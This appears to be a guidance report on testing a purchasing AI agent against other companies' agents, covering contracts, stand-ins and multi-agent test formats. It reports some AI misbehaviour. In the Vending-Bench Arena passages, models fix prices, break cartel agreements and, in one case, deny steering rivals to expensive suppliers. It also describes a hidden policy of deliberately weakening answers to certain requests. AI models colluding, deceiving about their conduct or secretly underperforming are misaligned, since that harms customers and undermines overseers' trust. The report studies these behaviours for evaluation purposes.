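Suppose a fault makes customers overpay by $40 on each of 300 orders an hour. If nobody notices for ten hours and the sellers have already shipped everything, the loss is $120,000. Another fault costs $5,000 an order but affects only two orders an hour. If it also lasts ten hours and customers can cancel half the orders, the loss is $50,000. The $40 fault should rank higher, unless the developer has reason to think it is much less likely than the other.

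An agent's actions are harder to reverse when they involve another organisation. Once an agent has committed its owner to a purchase, the seller may ship goods or hire subcontractors, and the owner can't undo the deal alone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. The company relied on Claude to classify the calls and could not see everything its customers' systems did afterwards.

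The loss per order should include losses to outsiders. If the purchasing agent gets low prices by persuading sellers to charge other buyers more, its owner's accounts will show only a saving.

Ranking by expected loss can put a rare disaster at the bottom of the list. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends identifying failures that would be unacceptable however well the system performs overall. Interactions that could cause these failures should stay on the list even if they are rare. The guidance also recommends considering what would happen if a safeguard failed, so a developer shouldn't rank a dangerous interaction low just because the agent has a spending cap.

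### Recording what is left out

Singapore AISI advises testers to map all the categories and variations first, then select cases from each, starting with a small sample. For the purchasing agent, running each scenario ten times with each seller would take 500 runs and might reveal a broken connection or a badly written scenario before the developer pays for 5,000. The map also gives the developer a list of what it has skipped, which it would lack if it began with whatever it could easily test.

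The record should give a reason for each omission, because different reasons call for different responses. If the developer leaves out a seller because it handles one order in a thousand, the developer only needs to check that this remains true. If it leaves out a major seller because it couldn't get access, it needs to test against a stand-in or limit what the agent may buy from that seller. The developer should also record what would make it reconsider each omission, such as the seller's share of orders passing 5 per cent.

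### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

No single company has all the information needed to choose which systems and interactions to test. Staufer and colleagues give the example of the software company HubSpot, whose product Breeze runs on OpenAI's models and lets businesses set up their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every setting in which its customers will use these agents, and the customers can't inspect the model. A model developer such as OpenAI may know even less about these settings. Anthropic, for example, says it has limited visibility into how its customers build their agents.

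A sensible rule is that the developer selects interactions that many deployers will share, and each deployer selects those particular to its own business.

| Step | Developer's part | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Tools and connections built into the agent | Marketplace accounts, files and tools added later |
| Counterparties | Systems that many customers will meet | Its own main suppliers' systems and any planned changes |
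| Ranking | Faults that every copy of the agent could have | Order sizes, spending limits and rights to cancel |
| Omissions | Telling deployers what it did not test | Testing or restricting what remains, and reporting problems |

When different companies build the model and the agent, the model developer is better placed to test general behavior, such as how the model responds to a lie or a rising price. The agent's developer should test the finished agent with its tools and instructions.

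The developer and deployers have to exchange information before the developer chooses which systems to test. If the purchasing agent's developer doesn't know that most of its customers buy from seller 7, it may leave testing that seller's system to the deployers, while each deployer assumes that the developer has tested such a popular system. A deployer that doesn't want to reveal its suppliers' names could still say which sales software they use and roughly how many orders it places.

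### Cutting down the number of runs

The developer of the purchasing agent has several alternatives to testing all 120 groups. The table assumes 500 runs for each seller or group, covering all five scenarios.

| Selection | Sellers or groups | Runs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller alone | 10 | 5,000 | Effects between sellers |
| One seller from each of four types, in threes | 4 | 2,000 | Differences within a type |
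| Two deliberately hostile sellers, alone | 2 | 1,000 | Harm from ordinary behaviour |
| The 12 most common groups | 12 | 6,000 | Rare or new combinations |
| Groups that include every pair | 17 | 8,500 | Effects that need three particular sellers |
| Every group of three | 120 | 60,000 | Larger groups and later versions |

Representative types save the most work when they are well chosen. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, selects partners by the best response each requires. A curt seller and a chatty one are much the same test if a buyer does best against both by waiting for a second offer, though selecting partners by their own behaviour would count them as different.

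*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses this method to select 12 partners from 24 candidates in one game and from 60 in another. It describes each best response by how often various events occur, then looks for the set of partners with the largest determinant, a number that approaches zero as members of the set become more alike. For two partners whose best responses have a similarity of *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the determinant is 1 − *s*², which is 0.96 when *s* is 0.2 and about 0.10 when *s* is 0.95. The method can't add a kind of behaviour that none of the candidates has.

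Testers can use worst-case counterparties to find out how badly the agent can do. *Pick Your Battles* (2021) explains that one could measure an agent by its result against the worst of all possible opponents, but in practice testers can only approximate this with a finite set of opponents. The approximation is good if the set includes one that can exploit the agent about as well as any possible opponent could. For the purchasing agent, one hostile seller might lie about its stock, and another might fill small orders honestly and then cheat on a large one. These tests would miss harms that arise when nobody is hostile, such as the high prices in Lee's simulated markets. They may also favour an overcautious agent that refuses to deal with honest sellers.

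Testing the most common mixes of systems is the best way for the developer to learn what customers will ordinarily experience. But if the developer tests only the 12 most common mixes, and these account for 70 per cent of a million orders a year, the other 300,000 orders will involve untested mixes.

Another option is to test only enough groups for every pair of sellers to appear together at least once. Gordon, Kuperberg and colleagues call such a collection a covering design in *Asymptotically optimal covering designs*. With ten sellers in groups of three, each seller has to be grouped with nine others, at most two at a time, so it must appear in at least five groups. That makes at least 50 places to fill, three to a group, which requires at least 17 groups.

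If a problem depends on two sellers, at least one of these groups will contain both, although the third seller might hide the problem. If it depends on three particular sellers, the chance that one of the groups contains all three is 17 in 120, or about 14 per cent. The German towns with three petrol stations showed that three-seller effects are possible.

A reasonable plan for the purchasing agent is to test each of the ten sellers alone, the 17 groups, and the two hostile sellers. That takes 14,500 runs, about a quarter of the number needed to test every group of three. The developer can assign sellers to the 17 groups in many ways, so it should choose an arrangement that includes as many of the highest-ranked groups as possible.

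### How selection goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to test only against convenient counterparties, such as copies of the agent or a partner company's demonstration product. *CooT* (2025), a study of agents that learn to cooperate, paired each test partner with an agent trained to respond to it. These pairs scored highly, but pairs that mixed partners and responders from different populations scored low. An agent tuned to its developer's own test partners may do equally badly with others. The study also compared four methods on three sets of partners, and their relative performance was stable. So a modest sample of counterparties may be enough to choose between two designs of the purchasing agent, even if it can't show how well either will do against an unfamiliar kind of seller.

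Developers may also assume that a person is on the other side. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. A human salesperson takes minutes to reply and gives up after a dozen messages, but a sales agent may reply in a second and continue for hundreds. A developer that has tested the purchasing agent only with people won't know whether it would ever end such an exchange.

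Indirect contact between agents is easy to overlook because the negotiation records can look normal. When a thousand purchasing agents all switch to the same cheap seller, each makes a sensible decision. To find the problem their combined decisions cause, the developer has to run many copies of its agent in one simulated market with the sellers. Copies are suitable for this test because the agent will encounter copies of itself once deployed.

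The last mistake is to treat one vendor's systems as several independent ones. The ten sales agents come from ten companies, but Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents they studied rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the ten might amount to three models with different instructions. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019), a study of a cooperative card game, warns that giving every partner equal weight may be undesirable when their strategies are too similar.

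Even models from different developers may not be independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Forecasting is very different from bargaining over laptops, though, and some of the agreement may reflect the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree more often than chance predicts because they all get easy questions right and hard ones wrong.

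If two models are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 58 per cent of questions. But if each is right on 95 per cent of the easy half and 45 per cent of the hard half, the figure rises to about 70 per cent, even if their errors are independent within each half. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

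How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to conclude. If the results for ten sellers have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they provide about as much information about sellers in general as 1.8 independent results would (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The correlation doesn't weaken the findings about those ten sellers, since the developer has tested each one, but it makes ten good results poor evidence about an eleventh seller whose agent runs on a different model.

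## Getting access to competitors' systems

The developer of the purchasing agent needs a way to run the sellers' systems it has chosen to test against. It can rent some within minutes. For others, it needs the makers' permission, and if they refuse, it needs a *stand-in*, a substitute that represents the missing system.

### Four kinds of access

The easiest system to access is a released model, through its public API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. If seller 7's sales agent runs on GPT, the developer can pay to use GPT, tell it to sell laptops, and have the purchasing agent bargain with it. But the developer has to guess seller 7's instructions, which may matter as much as the model. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated conversation in which a financial professional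 instructed GPT-4.1 to draft unethical advice. The model proposed putting 55 per cent of a cautious widow's portfolio into shares, including some very risky funds, and calculated that this would roughly triple the firm's fees.

A full product comes with its maker's own instructions, tools and safety filters, so it is closer to what the purchasing agent will meet. The developer can often subscribe to a seller's sales software or place orders with the seller. Running hundreds of automated tests is harder. OpenAI's consumer terms, in force since January 2026, forbid users from extracting output "automatically or programmatically", so a tester using the consumer version of ChatGPT would have to type each message by hand. Running 500 negotiations of 20 minutes each would take one person more than four working weeks.

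Testing a version of a competitor's model with its safeguards relaxed shows what the model does when a filter fails. Testing an unreleased version lets the two developers find a problem before either product is on sale. A developer needs the competitor's consent to get access to either version.

| Access | How to get it | What a test can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | Buy it, subject to the terms | How the model responds to the tester's agent | The real product's instructions, tools and filters |
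| Full product | Buy it; automated tests may need consent | What users' agents will meet | Behaviour that the filters hide, and why something happened |
| Safeguards relaxed | Consent | What could happen if a filter failed | How often it would happen in use |
| Unreleased version | Consent, and disclosure of a planned launch | Problems that a new version would bring | Changes made before launch |

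When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in June and early July 2025, they used released models through the API, and each company relaxed some of its filters for the other. Bowman and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's tests, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests. They warn that ChatGPT's additional instructions and filters, which they did not test, might block many of these requests. They also could not see the private reasoning that a model produces before it answers. They left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it needed an API that their tools did not support well. GPT-5 was not yet available, but OpenAI released it before the findings appeared on 27 August.

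### What the contracts allow

A developer that rents a competitor's model has to accept the competitor's terms. These mostly concern customers who might build a rival product, and it is often unclear how they apply to a customer who only wants to use the model for testing. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of late November 2026, with OpenAI's *Services Agreement* of May 2025 and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*.

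| Provider | Competing use | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No access "to build a competing product or service" | No reverse engineering or duplicating the services |
| OpenAI | No using output to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions | No reverse engineering |
| Google | No using the services to develop competing models | No reverse engineering, extracting or replicating any component |

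ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that a newer OpenAI agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, so a tester should check the current wording.

Anthropic's restriction is the broadest, because it covers any competing product and depends on why the customer is using Claude. Anthropic sells agents too, so a company that tests its own agent against Claude to improve it is arguably using Claude to build a competitor. OpenAI restricts only what customers do with the output. The purchasing agent's developer could read transcripts of its agent bargaining with GPT and then add a spending cap. If the developer also builds its own model, it could not safely train that model on the transcripts, because GPT wrote half of every conversation. This limits the developer, because further training is often the natural way to fix a model that bargains badly.

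Some uses of transcripts are safer. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, apparently an older version of its agreement, let customers use output to train models that mainly sort or label data, provided they didn't share those models with others. Under an exception like this, a tester could train a program to find lies or threats in thousands of negotiations.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions benchmarking in these restrictions, so testers have no written permission but face no clear ban. OpenAI does forbid customers to bypass its safety measures, so a test with relaxed safeguards needs consent. A provider can also end a test partway through. Anthropic, for example, may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the rules, and may end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

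### How Anthropic cut off OpenAI

The uncertainty about testing led to a public dispute in August 2025. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API after discovering that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing Wired, adds that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm.

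OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems is standard in the industry, and pointed out that it had not restricted Anthropic's access to OpenAI's API. Anthropic agreed that the practice is standard and said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse reports this as a promise to OpenAI, but The Decoder says Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify for access.

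Both companies may have had a point, because an engineer who finds that Claude does a task better has both measured a competitor's model and learned what to improve in their own. Despite the dispute, the companies published the results of their tests of each other's models less than four weeks later. They had agreed on those tests in advance, which is probably the safest arrangement for a tester.

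Cross-developer testing may not fit the exception Anthropic described. Benchmarking compares systems on the same tasks, and a safety evaluation usually examines one model. It is unclear whether a negotiation between Claude and another company's unreleased agent counts as either. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's commercial terms still contained no exception for testing, so a developer should get written permission for the test it plans instead of relying on a spokesperson's statement to the press.

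### Bans on owners, and copying through outputs

A month after the dispute, Anthropic barred any company from Claude if companies in unsupported regions, which include China and Russia, own more than 50 per cent of it, directly or indirectly, according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. The ban applies wherever the company operates, and The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that it also covers access through cloud services. A Chinese developer whose shopping agent will deal with American sellers may therefore have no permitted way to test the agent against Claude.

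Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and developers often do it legitimately with their own models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that by September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, and Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when they met American officials in July, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

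These disputes affect honest testers because a large test can look like copying. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said the volume, structure and focus of the campaigns' prompts distinguished them from normal use. But a tester also sends thousands of similar prompts on one subject. At ten exchanges a run, the purchasing agent's 14,500 runs would produce 145,000 exchanges. If all of them involved Claude, that would be nearly the 150,000 Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

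A provider that suspects copying may also change what the tester sees. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes the outcry and Anthropic's decision to make these safeguards visible. If the safeguards had stayed hidden, a developer testing a new model against Fable 5 could have triggered them and recorded results that no ordinary user would get. Visible safeguards can still interrupt a test, but the tester knows which runs to discard.

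### Keeping a launch secret

Two unreleased systems can't be tested together unless at least one company tells somebody else about its plans. But most of the problem disappears once one of them is on sale, because the company that releases later can test against the version already there. The gap is widest when launches are close together. Suppose five competitors each release a new version every 26 weeks, at random times, and a test takes the last two weeks before a launch. Each competitor has a 1 in 13 chance of releasing in those two weeks, so the chance that at least one does is

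1 − (12/13)⁵ ≈ 0.33.

About a third of launches would therefore involve at least one version that was not available when the test began. The developer can test against that version soon after release, but its customers would use the untested combination in the meantime.

Testing against a competitor's released model can also reveal the tester's plans, because the traffic goes to the competitor's computers. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that Anthropic attributed one distillation campaign to Moonshot partly by matching metadata (technical details attached to each request) to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch. A tester should assume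 that a competitor could notice a sudden burst of negotiations about laptops just as easily.

The contracts partly protect what a developer reveals when it tests a competitor's system. Anthropic may not train models on its business customers' inputs and outputs, and OpenAI may not use its business customers' inputs and outputs to improve its services unless they agree. However, OpenAI may use them to prevent abuse, and Anthropic can require a customer to provide information to verify its identity and how it is using Claude. A developer can reveal less by testing throughout the year instead of only before a launch, and by using invented customers and products in its tests. It should not use false accounts, because Anthropic has identified copying partly by looking for them.

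### The risk of theft

The more access a competitor has to a developer's model, the more it can usually steal. A competitor that rents the model can copy some of its abilities by collecting its answers, and one that has a version without safeguards could leak it to people who want help with a crime. The worst case would be the loss of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because whoever has them can run the model outside the developer's control. But a tester can do its work without the weights, since it only needs to send messages and receive replies.

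Limiting the number of exchanges would also make copying harder. One approved account limited to 200,000 exchanges would give a tester more than enough for the purchasing agent's test, but too few for the campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax, which used 3.4 million and 13 million exchanges. DeepSeek's campaign would still fall within the limit, so the developer would also need other measures, such as restricting the account to the agreed scenarios and closing it when the test ends.

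These risks justify care with relaxed or unreleased versions, but they are a poor reason to refuse a tester the model that anyone else can rent, since someone who wanted to copy it could buy the same answers.

### What rivals may not tell each other

Competition law hardly affects a developer that rents a competitor's model and tests it alone, because the two companies exchange no plans. It matters when they have to arrange access together. In both the European Union and the United States, competitors may not agree to limit competition, and exchanging information about their future conduct can be illegal even if they never agree on a price. Planned prices, discounts and production are the riskiest subjects, and unannounced product features and launch dates can be sensitive too. Information that is public, old or combined from many companies is usually much safer to share.

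Companies can break competition law even when they meet for a technical purpose. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had used technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust to avoid competing to clean it better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, while Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of the cooperation, such as standardising the opening through which drivers add the cleaning fluid. By analogy, two AI developers could probably agree on a message format for a test, but they should not agree to limit how safe they make their products.

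The law also makes some allowance for joint technical work. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research ventures, including the testing of prototypes. It requires courts to weigh a venture's effects on competition instead of condemning it automatically, and partners that notify the authorities in time are liable only for actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. It does not protect exchanges about prices or sales that the venture doesn't reasonably need. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Their statement was not about AI, but a description of a dangerous interaction between two agents is similar information. Companies that are unsure can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells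 them whether it currently intends to challenge their plan.

Testing pricing agents is especially difficult because the results may help the companies collude. For example, a seller might learn that its rival's agent matches price cuts immediately, the pattern that seems to have kept margins high at the German petrol stations. The developers should therefore use invented products and costs, keep the detailed results from staff who set prices or sales strategy, and exchange only the results each needs to fix its own agent. A neutral host could hold the remaining results.

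### Whether secrecy is an excuse

Developers that blame competitors' secrecy for their failure to test are often making an excuse, because the duty concerns deployed systems, which companies release for other people to use. Lee's simulated markets and Zhu and colleagues' negotiations mixed different developers' models, and neither needed access to an unreleased product. If the purchasing agent's developer has done nothing comparable, competitors' secrecy about upcoming launches does not explain why.

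Lack of access is a better excuse when the risk depends on something public access doesn't provide. By testing with a rented GPT model, a developer can learn that the purchasing agent gives in to a seller who repeats a false deadline, but not whether seller 7's product has a filter that blocks such lies or a tool that makes them more convincing. A company under an ownership ban may not even be able to rent the model, and a competitor may be unsure whether its contract allows it to act on the results.

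The purchasing agent's developer should therefore start by testing against what it can buy, and explain exactly what remains untested. A useful explanation would be "We could not test against seller 7's product, but our agent resisted false deadlines from the model that product runs on," rather than just "Our competitors' systems are confidential." A competitor that sells its model to everyone but forbids rivals to use it for testing is partly responsible for the secrecy, and a clause permitting safety tests would do it little harm.

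### Choosing a stand-in

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are the best stand-ins for many purposes. The tester can run one on its own computers, so no competitor sees the traffic, and can keep the same version for as long as it likes. It can also change the model's instructions or remove safeguards if the licence permits. If a seller's agent runs on the same model, the stand-in may lack only the seller's instructions and tools. If the seller uses Claude or GPT, an open-weight stand-in will be a different model from the seller's, but testing against one may still show whether the purchasing agent copes with unfamiliar behaviour.

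An older version of the right product will share some of its successor's behavior, but it can be much weaker. In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-3.5 was a far less profitable seller than GPT-4.1, so a buyer tested only against the older model would have faced an easy opponent. Older versions also go out of date quickly. The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months.

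The developer can also build a stand-in from a system's public behaviour. Its trial customers may have records of negotiations with seller 7, or it may place some orders itself. It can then instruct another model to behave the same way, for example to "open 8 per cent above the list price and concede slowly". Training the stand-in on a competitor's outputs might produce a closer imitation, but this is a form of distillation. Anthropic's ban on duplicating its services and Google's on replicating any component could apply even if the developer never sold the result. OpenAI's clause concerns models that compete with its products, so it is less clearly an obstacle to a private stand-in.

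Copies of the developer's own agent are the cheapest substitute for competitors' systems, but they can mislead. Lee's results give a rough idea of the error. For the seven mixed markets, averaging the same-model scores gave estimates that were off by 0.22 on average, on a scale where the distance from competition to monopoly is 1. Some of that error may be due to chance.

### Checking a stand-in against the real system

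A stand-in should predict behaviour that the developer did not use to build it. If the developer has records of 400 real negotiations with seller 7, it could build the stand-in from 300 and keep the other 100 for checking. It would then give the stand-in the same situations as in those 100 negotiations and compare its opening prices, its concessions after each offer, and how often it refuses a deal with seller 7's behaviour.

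A stand-in that closely matches a competitor's system on single replies can still mislead a tester, because small errors can build up. In a hypothetical variation of the booksellers' case, profnath still charges 0.9983 times its rival's price, but bordeebook charges 1.003 times profnath's, so the price rises by about 0.13 per cent a round. If a tester's stand-in for bordeebook uses 1.001 instead, its replies are only 0.2 per cent too low, but the price falls by about 0.07 per cent a round. After 500 rounds, a $100 book would cost about $191 in the real market and $70 in the test, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the two systems push the price down.

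The developer should therefore compare whole negotiations too, even if it can run only a few with the real seller. A small sample can expose a bad stand-in but can't prove that one is accurate. If 50 real negotiations produce no deadlocks, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The comparison is valid only for the version the seller was using at the time, so the developer needs to repeat it after a major update.

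A developer with almost no access to the real system can still check its method for building a stand-in. It might ask a team that has never seen the developer's previous agent to build a stand-in for that agent, using only the kind of information available about seller 7. If that stand-in fails to predict how the previous agent negotiates, the developer has little reason to trust its stand-in for seller 7. Success would be weaker evidence, because the team may share the company's ideas about how to build agents.

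Such shared ideas are one reason Reid and colleagues rate simulated counterparties below joint testing. They also point out that tacit collusion and deceptive bargaining arise only when the counterparties pursue genuinely different goals. In a joint test, the competitor's agent already has the tactics that a company would develop if its income depended on getting a high price. A tester can tell a stand-in to seek a high price but may not think of those tactics.

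Joint testing is better for learning what will happen in ordinary use, provided companies bring the agents they actually sell. A stand-in may be better for extreme cases, because competitors are unlikely to supply an agent that lies about its stock for a hundred rounds, and the developer can build one in an afternoon.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing against a range of stand-ins, which makes the accuracy of any single one less important. The purchasing agent's developer could vary how quickly seller 7's stand-in concedes, how honest it is, and how long it negotiates before giving up. If the agent overpays against every version, it needs fixing whatever the real seller is like. If it overpays only when the seller concedes very slowly, the developer can check its customers' records or ask seller 7 to find out whether the real seller does that.

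## Running the tests and reading the results

Once a developer has counterparties to test against, whether real systems or stand-ins, it must decide how the systems will interact and what to measure. Tests can range from a single negotiation between two agents to a simulated market run for a year. Fuller tests come closer to real use, but they cost more and their results are harder to interpret.

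| Format | What the tester needs | What to measure | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of pairs | Several agents and a set of scenarios | Success and failure in each pairing, for both sides | A bad match between two particular agents |
| Replacement in a population | A working group of agents, and an older agent or fixed rule to replace | The change for the new agent, for each rival and for everyone together | Gains at other people's expense, and harms that begin at a certain market share |
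| Long simulated market | Customers, suppliers, stock, money and months of simulated time | Prices, unfilled orders, bankruptcies and treatment of outsiders | Price-fixing, spirals and slow decline |
| Hostile counterparty | An agent built to cheat | The largest loss, how often cheating works, and how many honest deals the agent refuses | Weaknesses that others could exploit |

### A table of pairs

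The simplest format is a table with one row and one column for each agent. Each cell gives the result when the row's agent meets the column's agent. The cells on the diagonal show *self-play*, in which an agent meets a copy of itself, and the others show *cross-play*.

Cross-play became a standard test in research on cooperation, where self-play can be badly misleading. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents that practise only with copies of themselves can develop private codes, in which a hint about red cards might mean "throw away your oldest card". A partner from another training run won't have learned the code. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), citing work by Hu and colleagues from 2020, notes that such agents score significantly worse in cross-play than in self-play.

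Language models may have less of this problem. On Hanabi's scale of 0 to 25, xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 with copies of itself and OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini and up to four copies of o4-mini scored in between. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from a single pair of models. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also found little difference between the two kinds of play across all 25 pairings of five driving agents. The five agents came from separate runs of the same training method, so they differed less from each other than two companies' products would.

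Self-play can also make an agent look weaker than it is. In the game Werewolf, the werewolves are a secret minority who try to avoid detection by the other players. *SocialGym* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini won 37 per cent of its games as the werewolves against copies of itself and 89 per cent against other models, perhaps because its copies were harder to fool. A developer therefore can't correct its self-play results by subtracting a standard amount.

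The purchasing agent only buys, so its developer could test just one row of the table, with the ten sellers' agents as columns. Adding a few other buying agents makes that row much easier to interpret. Suppose the purchasing agent completes an average of 92 per cent of suitable deals across all sellers, seller 7's agent averages 90 per cent across all buyers, and the average for the whole table is 91 per cent. If nothing were unusual about this pair, it would complete about 92 + 90 − 91 = 91 per cent. A result of 70 per cent would suggest a problem between these two agents, since both do well with others.

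The table should record the outcome for both sides. Suppose a customer values a laptop at $1,000 and the seller can supply it for $700. Any sale creates a gain of $300, and the price only determines how they split it. The old purchasing agent pays $850 and closes 98 deals out of 100. A new version insists on $800 and closes 90.

| Per 100 negotiations | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' gain | $14,700 | $18,000 |
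| Sellers' gain | $14,700 | $9,000 |
| Combined gain | $29,400 | $27,000 |

If the developer measured only its customers' savings, it would see a 22 per cent improvement and miss the eight extra deadlocks, which left buyers and sellers $2,400 worse off in total.

### Replacing one agent in a working group

A test of two agents can't show how they affect everyone else. To find out, the tester can place the new agent in a group that already works without it. Melting Pot, a collection of more than 80 test scenarios that DeepMind published in 2021, did this for game-playing agents. The agents under test joined others they had never trained with, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as newcomers to an established group. Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) note in *CEO Arena* that Melting Pot's measures included how well the other agents did and how unequal the results were.

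The 2024 Concordia contest applied much the same idea to language-model agents. Entrants' agents had to interact with unfamiliar partners in situations described in ordinary language, such as haggling. The organisers concluded that the agents still adapted poorly to new situations, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

CEO Arena is the most useful recent model for a developer, because it measures a new agent's effects on its rivals separately from its own success. Yan and colleagues had eight language models from six developers run eight companies, identical at the start, for 500 simulated days. The models set prices, ordered stock, and spent money on advertising and research. In each comparison run, a fixed set of rules took over one company while the other seven kept their models and could adapt to the change. For each replacement,

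change for the market = change for the company itself + changes for its seven rivals.

Yan and colleagues ran the full line-up and each of the eight replacements with three random seeds (numbers that fix chance events in the simulated economy), for a total of 27 runs. The table shows average results for four of the models compared with the fixed rules, in thousands of dollars.

| Model | Its own company | Seven rivals together | Whole market |
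|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 | +467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | −221 | −90 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53 | +109 | +56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55 | −518 | −573 |

GPT-5.6 Sol added the most to its own company's result, but its rivals lost more than the company gained. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro did almost equally badly for their own companies, but rivals did better alongside Gemini and far worse alongside DeepSeek. Their developers would have missed this difference if they had tested only for profit.

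Yan and colleagues hypothesize that Sol took more customers from its rivals, while Astra's rivals saved more on spending than they lost in sales. The effects on individual rivals were unstable. After two more repetitions with one of the seeds, only four of the 56 effects of one model on another were larger than their standard deviation between runs.

The market total has a serious gap because it covers the companies' results but not their customers'. If all eight companies had charged more and kept most of their sales, the total would have risen. For the purchasing agent, the developer should also record the prices that other buyers pay and the orders that no seller can fill. It should use the version now in service as the agent to replace, so that the comparison shows what the new version would change.

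The developer should also vary how many of the buyers use its agent. Suppose 100 businesses order laptops in the same hour and each of the ten sellers can fill 30 orders. Ordinary buyers spread their orders evenly, while every copy of the agent chooses the cheapest seller. If ten businesses use the agent, the cheapest seller receives ten orders from them and nine from the others, and fills them all. If 50 use it, that seller receives 55 orders and can't fill 25 of them. The shortage begins when more than 22 businesses use the agent, so a test at a market share of 5 or 10 per cent would not reveal it. The margins in small German petrol markets had a similar threshold.

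### A simulated year of selling

Some failures take time to develop, so a long market simulation can reveal problems that a test of a single negotiation would miss. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench has a model run a vending machine for a simulated year. Lukas Petersson (2025) reports in *Vending-Bench* that every model in the original version had runs that broke down. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and some fell into repetitive "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

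In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised price-fixing in Vending-Bench Arena, the version of Vending-Bench in which vending machines compete. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3, and that Claude also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

The July round pitted Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, the models knew they were writing to other AIs but not which ones. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus. Across six runs, Opus broke 11 agreements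 with its competitors, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one.

The prices customers pay are a better measure of collusion than the agents' promises to each other, and they also work when agents coordinate without exchanging messages. In this case, after both agents had broken their agreement, their price was still only a cent below the level they had fixed. A tester who counted only broken agreements might conclude that competition had ended the cartel.

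Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a September round with newer models. The table compares each model's average final balance over six runs in which it ran a machine alone with its average over four Arena games.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
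| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

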